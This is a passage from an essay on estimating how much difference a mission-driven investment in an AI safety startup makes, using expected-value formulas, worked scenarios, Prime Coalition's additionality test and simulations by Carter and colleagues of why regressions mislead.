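| Chance that the company's work depends on this investor | 10% | 40% |
| Expected difference the investor makes | 0.5 | 11.2 |

The security product is more valuable because many more customers use it, but they could buy from one of the five rivals if the company closed. Even an investor certain to be decisive would make a difference of only 5, less than half as much as the investor in the test, who has a 40% chance of being decisive. If the security product did useful things that its rivals' products didn't, so that 30% of the company's work were irreplaceable, its investor's expected difference would rise from 0.5 to 3.

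The test may have no rivals because other researchers considered the idea and decided it wouldn't work. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of working, a 30% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of giving labs false confidence, which would do 40 units of harm. The average value of the work is then 12 instead of 40, and the investor's expected difference falls to about 3.4, still nearly seven times the figure for the security company.

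If false confidence would do 100 units of harm, the expected difference is zero. If it would do more, funding the test does more harm than good on average, and the investor's 40% chance of being decisive is a reason not to invest. The same $500,000 would be safer in the security company, where it would change very little.

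## How to estimate the difference one investment makes

Before agreeing to a deal, an investor can combine the questions about the company and its funding into one rough number. The simplest version multiplies the company's expected safety benefit by the two factors introduced at the start:

*investor's difference = company's expected safety benefit × share others would not supply × share that depends on this investor*

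If others would not supply 30% of a startup's benefit, and 20% of that portion depends on the investor, the investor can claim 6% of the total benefit. The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are invented.

The 20% is the chance that nobody replaces the cheque, multiplied by the share of its work the company would then lose. A 25% chance of losing 80% of the work gives 20%, and so does an 80% chance of losing 25% of it. Even if nobody else would replace the money, the investment may make little difference if the company could do nearly as much without it.

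Multiplying two averages can understate the result, because a danger that few people take seriously tends to attract neither rivals nor investors. An investor might think a startup's field is equally likely to be crowded or neglected. The two shares might be 10% and 5% in a crowded field, and 50% and 35% in a neglected one. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but the investor's expected share is 9% instead of 6%, and nearly all of it comes from the neglected case. Multiplying the shares within each case and then averaging the results is therefore more accurate.

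Grant-makers already make rough estimates of this kind. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes staff using quick models to compare a grant's expected benefits with its cost. These estimates have a wide margin of error. If the 30% could be between 15% and 45%, and the 20% between 10% and 30%, the investor's share could be between 1.5% and 13.5%. That range can still settle a decision if the investment would be worthwhile even at 1%, or a waste even at 15%.

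### Adding later investors and changes in conduct

An investor can also improve a company that would have found the money elsewhere. Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, allow for this in a formula for development finance institutions, government-backed bodies that invest in poorer countries:

*expected impact = Δ + π × Ω*

Ω stands for benefits that a private investor's money would also have produced, such as jobs. π is the probability that no private investor would have invested. Δ is the improvement this institution makes in either case, for example by insisting on higher environmental standards. For an AI safety startup, Δ might be the value of test results that the founders publish only because the investor asked them to.

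The first formula can include such changes in conduct, along with any later investors the company attracts:

*investor's difference = expected safety benefit × share others would not supply × (money + later investors + conduct)*

Each term in brackets is a percentage of the company's work. If the money accounts for 20%, later investors for 3% and conduct for 2%, the total is 25%, and the investor's claim rises from 6% to 7.5%.

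The extra terms make it easy to count the same effect twice. If the 20% assumes that the round would collapse, it already includes the loss of the other investors' $2.5 million, so the investor can't count that sum again as money it attracted. The term for later investors should cover only cases in which somebody else would have replaced the cheque, because the first term already includes all the later rounds of a company that would otherwise have closed. If the expected benefit assumes that the company keeps its unprofitable tests, the investor can't add more benefit for persuading it to keep them.

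Some claims also contradict each other. *The three pathways to impact investing additionality* (Brown, 2025) names the pathways sacrifice, savvy and support, and treats the first two as mutually exclusive. An investor can't claim both that others refused a deal because its return was too low (sacrifice) and that those others overlooked a bargain (savvy). Support can accompany either, but Brown warns that much of the help that increases a company's impact also improves its business, so an ordinary investor might have provided it too.

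The estimate should also subtract what later funders' money would otherwise have achieved. Jonathan Harris, of the Total Portfolio Project, gives the example of an organisation that would do 14 million units of good. Its later funders would otherwise have done 1.4 million units, which leaves 12.6 million. An illustrative 21% chance that another organisation would have done the same work reduces this to about 10 million.

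### What the investment costs

The main cost is the expected return the investor gives up, such as the $125,000 implicit gift in a generous valuation. Staff time and fees are further costs. Maginnis, Lee and Dokle (2026) interviewed nine organisations that finance small farming and food businesses for *Making Catalytic Capital Count*. The ways these organisations paid for their additionality included above-market management fees, separate budgets for advice, and capital that absorbs the first losses. Their backers rarely saw these costs, so anyone investing through a fund should ask about them.

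An investor who gives up $125,000 on a $500,000 investment should compare it with a $125,000 grant, because the other $375,000 could have gone into ordinary shares. Suppose the startup's expected safety benefit equals what $5 million of good grants would achieve today, and the investment accounts for 6% of that benefit. The investment is then worth $300,000 of grants, or $2.40 for each dollar given up, so it is a better choice than the grant.

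The answer changes if the whole $500,000 would otherwise have gone to grants this year. The investor can still expect proceeds worth $375,000 in today's money, but perhaps not for ten years. If dangerous AI may arrive sooner, or other donors will have plenty of money by then, a grant made then might do half as much good as one made today. The proceeds would therefore do as much good as $187,500 in grants today. Adding the $300,000 brings the investment's total to $487,500, slightly less than granting the money now. If later grants were as useful as today's, the total would be $675,000.

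Donors disagree about how much delay matters. The essay *when you donate can matter more than where* argues that the best donations come from people with good taste who spot opportunities early, and that making grants quickly can matter a great deal. Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) puts more weight on recycling capital, since returned money can support another company after a grant would have run out. It also describes reliable subsidy as necessary for building markets that include neglected businesses, rather than as a way to make up for poor fund performance.

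Acumen, a nonprofit that invests in businesses serving poor people, similarly compared its investments with grants. According to Alliance magazine, Acumen used its "Best Available Charitable Option" method to compare a loan to a Tanzanian bed-net company with a grant to a charity distributing nets. The method gives a net cost per unit of social impact, according to GO Lab, a research centre at Oxford.

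For a safety startup, the unit might be a published test of a leading AI model. If an investor gives up $125,000 and the startup publishes ten tests, each seems to cost $12,500, far less than the $30,000 a nonprofit might need per test. But if eight of the ten would have been published without the investment, each of the two extra tests costs $62,500. The same correction applies to the nonprofit's $30,000, because the nonprofit might have found another donor.

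Even a tiny difference can justify an investment that costs almost nothing. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which argues for funds such as SAIF, says today's investors in safety startups "are chasing returns". If they're right about the returns and would otherwise have bought ordinary shares, an investor who makes a 1% difference to the same startup gets $50,000 worth of safety work for free. Low additionality is then a poor reason to refuse the deal, if the company's work does more good than harm. But such a small difference is a poor reason to spend a grant budget on it.

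### A boom, a slump and a first cheque

Each of the three scenarios below involves a $500,000 investment. In the first two, it is part of the usual $3 million round. In the third, it goes to two researchers who haven't yet founded a company. If the company lasts, its safety work is worth as much as $10 million of grants made today.

| | Boom | Slump | First cheque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company lasts | 50% | 20% | 15% |
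| Expected safety benefit | $5 million | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Share others would not supply | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that nobody replaces the money | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Work lost if nobody does | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share that depends on the money | 2% | 35% | 40% |
| Added by attracting later investors | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Added by changing conduct | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| **Investor's difference** | **$50,000** | **$360,000** | **$300,000** |
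| Expected return given up | $0 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Extra staff time | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Difference per dollar given up | $1.25 | $2.57 | $2.00 |

In the boom, the money by itself is worth only $20,000, half the cost of the extra staff time. The deal is worthwhile only because the investor also attracts later investors and changes what the company does. In the slump, the company will probably fail, yet the investor makes the largest difference because few others are willing to invest. This estimate depends heavily on how much work the company would lose without the money. If the company would lose 20% instead of 50%, the difference the investor makes falls to $192,000, or $1.37 per dollar given up.

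The investment compares less well if the $500,000 would otherwise have gone to grants today. Assuming again that grants made from the proceeds do half as much good, the investment is worth $260,000 in the boom, $520,000 in the slump and $455,000 with the first cheque, measured in grants made today. It beats the $500,000 grant only in the slump, by $20,000.

The first cheque could be much smaller, however. If $100,000 would get the two researchers to start, and they could raise the rest from others, the expected return given up falls to $22,000. Adding the same $40,000 of staff time brings the total to $62,000, so the investor makes a difference of $4.84 per dollar given up. An investor should therefore ask what the smallest sum is that would change the founders' decision.

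In a slump, the investor also has to judge how long the company will need help. Harvey Koh of the Catalytic Capital Consortium, quoted in Prime Coalition's *Prime’s Additionality Screening Methods Featured in Impact Alpha*, distinguishes temporary funding gaps from structural ones that need sustained support. A startup with paying customers may need one bridge round until the market recovers. A startup that tests AI systems for loss of control, and whose beneficiaries don't pay, may need mission-driven money in every round, so the investor should estimate the cost of several rounds before joining the first.

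### What to ask before the deal

The most useful facts are about offers from other investors. An investor can ask who has offered money, on what terms and by what date, and ask to see the written offers. Prime Coalition, the climate nonprofit, also asks how long a company has been raising money, roughly how many investors it has approached and what they said. It asks whether, without Prime, the company would miss its deadline for closing the round, and what would happen if it did.

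The founders should then explain what they will do if the investor says no. A plan to close the round at $2.5 million in March is more informative than "We'll keep raising." The investor can also ask for two budgets, one with its $500,000 and one without, to see what the money changes. If the smaller budget cuts two salespeople but keeps every safety researcher, the investment may do little for safety in the short run.

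Everyone involved has reasons to give biased answers. Founders are tempted to call every investor essential, but Carter and colleagues point out that founders also tend to believe everyone will want to invest in their company, which leads them to understate how much any one investor matters. An investor will probably get more honest answers by asking about other offers before explaining why it wants to know.

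A fund's deal team usually knows the most about the alternatives, but its pay may depend partly on how many deals it completes. The fund also wants to impress its own backers. Maginnis and colleagues found that funds assessed their additionality in ways ranging from a yes or no to formal scores tied to targets for the whole portfolio. Few funds reported on it formally, and their donors seldom asked.

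Co-investors may exaggerate the need for a mission-driven investor because they want someone to fill the round or take the riskiest position. Investors who stayed out of a company that succeeded may later claim that they would have funded it. What they wrote when they turned it down is better evidence.

Offering something that nobody else offers doesn't prove that an investment made a difference either. Carter and colleagues give the example of a development institution whose loans last longer than any available locally. A business may choose the longer loan even though it would have managed with a shorter one from a private bank. Likewise, a founder who accepts a mission-driven investor's generous SAFE might have signed a harsher one from somebody else.

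### Prime Coalition's test

Prime Coalition requires every investment to meet a test of additionality. The idea came from American tax law, which since 1969 has let private foundations count certain investments towards their required grants. To qualify, a foundation must show that it would not have made the investment if not for its charitable purpose. Prime, a public charity, faces a looser rule but chooses to apply the strict one.

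Prime applies three tests to a company. The company's technology must be able to avoid or remove at least half a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, conventional investors must be unlikely to provide enough suitable funding, and the business must be able to deliver the impact. Different people judge each test, so someone who is excited by the technology doesn't also decide whether the company needs Prime.

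For the second test, Prime consults a committee of conventional investors who approve investments in their day jobs, know the sector and mostly back companies at a slightly later stage. Prime asks whether they would invest, and if not, why not. It also asks whether the money they would offer could do harm, for instance by pushing the company to put sales ahead of cutting emissions. An AI safety fund could recruit partners from firms that lead Series A rounds in AI security, and ask whether they would expect a startup to drop its tests for loss of control.

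If the committee thinks a promising company will raise money without help, Prime counts this as good news, does not invest, and invites other investors to take its place. Most venture funds would find this strange because they look for companies that other investors also want.

Unusually, Prime also checks the committee's forecasts. When Prime wrote its account, the committee had considered 103 companies, and 85% had passed the additionality test. Prime invested in a quarter of those, and reports what happened over the next six months to 68 companies it didn't fund.

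| Committee's forecast | Raised a round | Did not raise a round |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to raise money without Prime | 9 | 45 |
| Likely to raise money without Prime | 9 | 5 |

Prime puts the committee's accuracy at 78%, only slightly above the 74% it would have achieved by predicting that none of the 68 companies would raise money. But 64% of the companies the committee expected to succeed raised a round, compared with 17% of those it expected to struggle, although the first group had only 14 companies.

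The 17% figure is probably too low for the companies Prime did fund. Those companies had also passed its tests of impact and commercial potential, so other investors may have found them more attractive than the companies Prime declined. Some of the declined companies may have raised money in the seventh month, or lost investors who heard about Prime's decision. Even so, a record like this is much better evidence than a fund's claim that its companies needed its investment.

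Prime has learned to be careful about judging a company's need for funding by its field. A company in an underfunded field may have well-connected founders who can raise money easily, while an unusual company in a popular field may struggle to raise it. The same goes for AI safety. A startup testing for loss of control may not need help if its founder is a famous researcher, and an agent-security startup with an unfashionable method may need it badly.

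A pass-or-fail test can also reject good investments. If one company has an 80% chance of needing the investor and would do 10 units of good, the expected difference is 8. If another has a 30% chance and would do 100 units, the expected difference is 30, but it could fail the test. Carter and colleagues therefore recommend using a probability, which investors can weigh against the size of the benefit. Prime's rule makes more sense for charitable money, because it is scarce and investing it has to be justified against making grants.

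### Why more data may not settle the question

Looking at hundreds of deals to see whether mission-driven money increases total investment would be more convincing. Carter and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer. They created 90 countries, each with 50 possible projects in each of 20 periods. Private investors funded every remaining project whose expected return was high enough. In one version, development institutions chose projects that private investors would have funded anyway, so their money added nothing. In another, they chose only projects that private investors would have refused, so all their money added to the total.

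The researchers then analysed the data as an outsider would, without seeing the true expected returns. When the institutions' money added nothing to total investment, a standard regression estimated on average that each dollar of it raised the total by $3.50. When every dollar was additional, the same regression estimated that each one reduced the total by $2.36. Adjusting for the observable quality of projects reduced the errors, but even with perfect measurements of that quality, the estimates were $0.21 and $0.75, when the right answers were zero and $1.

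The regression failed because countries with many good projects attract both development institutions and other investors. Total investment is therefore high where the institutions invest, even if their money causes none of it. If the institutions instead seek out projects that others refuse, their money goes where total investment is low. Figures for AI safety would have the same flaw, because a year with many promising startups attracts both mission-driven and mainstream investors.

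More sophisticated methods also had problems. One used changes in the institutions' overall budgets, assuming these were unrelated to conditions in any one country. But an institution may raise its budget because the countries it favours have more good projects. The same problem would arise if a mission-driven fund found it easier to raise money when AI safety startups were doing well.

Records of individual deals can be just as misleading. In another simulation, the institutions again added nothing, but a researcher comparing the types of project that institutions and private investors funded would have judged 73% of the institutions' 1,200 deals to be additional. The institutions chose first and took most of the projects in their range, so private investors seemed uninterested in such projects. A mission-driven fund that hears first about every loss-of-control startup could wrongly appear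 additional for the same reason.

The simulations show that these methods can fail, but they don't measure how much difference real investors make. Patrick Carter's team wrote for the Center for Global Development that "we don't know the answer, and probably never will" to whether development finance institutions add to investment. The simulations also assume that private investors have enough money for every good project, so money displaced from one project never funds another that would otherwise have gone without. Carter also worked for CDC Group, Britain's development finance institution, which faces constant demands to prove its additionality and might welcome the conclusion that nobody can. But the code is public, and the reasoning is easy to follow.

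### Learning from past decisions

Carter and colleagues suggest a form of process tracing in which investors specify in advance what they would expect to see if a company needed their money and if it didn't. An investor might start with a 50% chance that a startup needs the money, then learn that 30 other investors have turned it down. If that happens to 60% of startups that need the money and 20% of those that don't, the chance rises to 75%. The investor then hears that an existing shareholder has offered to cover half the gap. If this is three times as likely for a startup that doesn't need the money, the chance falls back to 50%.

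As this example suggests, an investor may learn little from the evidence. Carter and colleagues caution that a deal produces few observable clues, but they still think an honest range, such as a 60% to 80% chance that the investment is additional, is more useful than a confident yes.

A fund can also check these probabilities by recording its predictions, including those for startups it rejects. About 30% of the rejected startups it gave a 30% chance of raising money elsewhere should do so. If 60% do, the fund has been overestimating how much startups need it. It should also record the valuation and date of each round, because a rejection still hurt a startup that raised the same sum eight months later at half the valuation.

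Tracking rejected startups also allows a fairer comparison of results. A fund could score every candidate before deciding which to fund, then compare those just above its cut-off with those just below, as Howell did for energy grants. This only works if the fund doesn't adjust the scores after choosing its favourites, because the cut-off would then just reflect its choices. It should track the companies' safety work as well as the money they raise.

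A single small fund could not learn much this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the startup survival rate from 30% to 50%, a researcher would need roughly 90 companies on each side of the line. Five funds, each contributing three companies per side every year, would take six years to reach that number.

A lottery among the borderline candidates would give an even cleaner estimate, because chance alone would decide who got the money. Carter and colleagues dismiss the idea for development institutions, whose deals average nearly $9 million and are expensive to prepare. A group of mission-driven funds could afford to try it with first cheques of $100,000.
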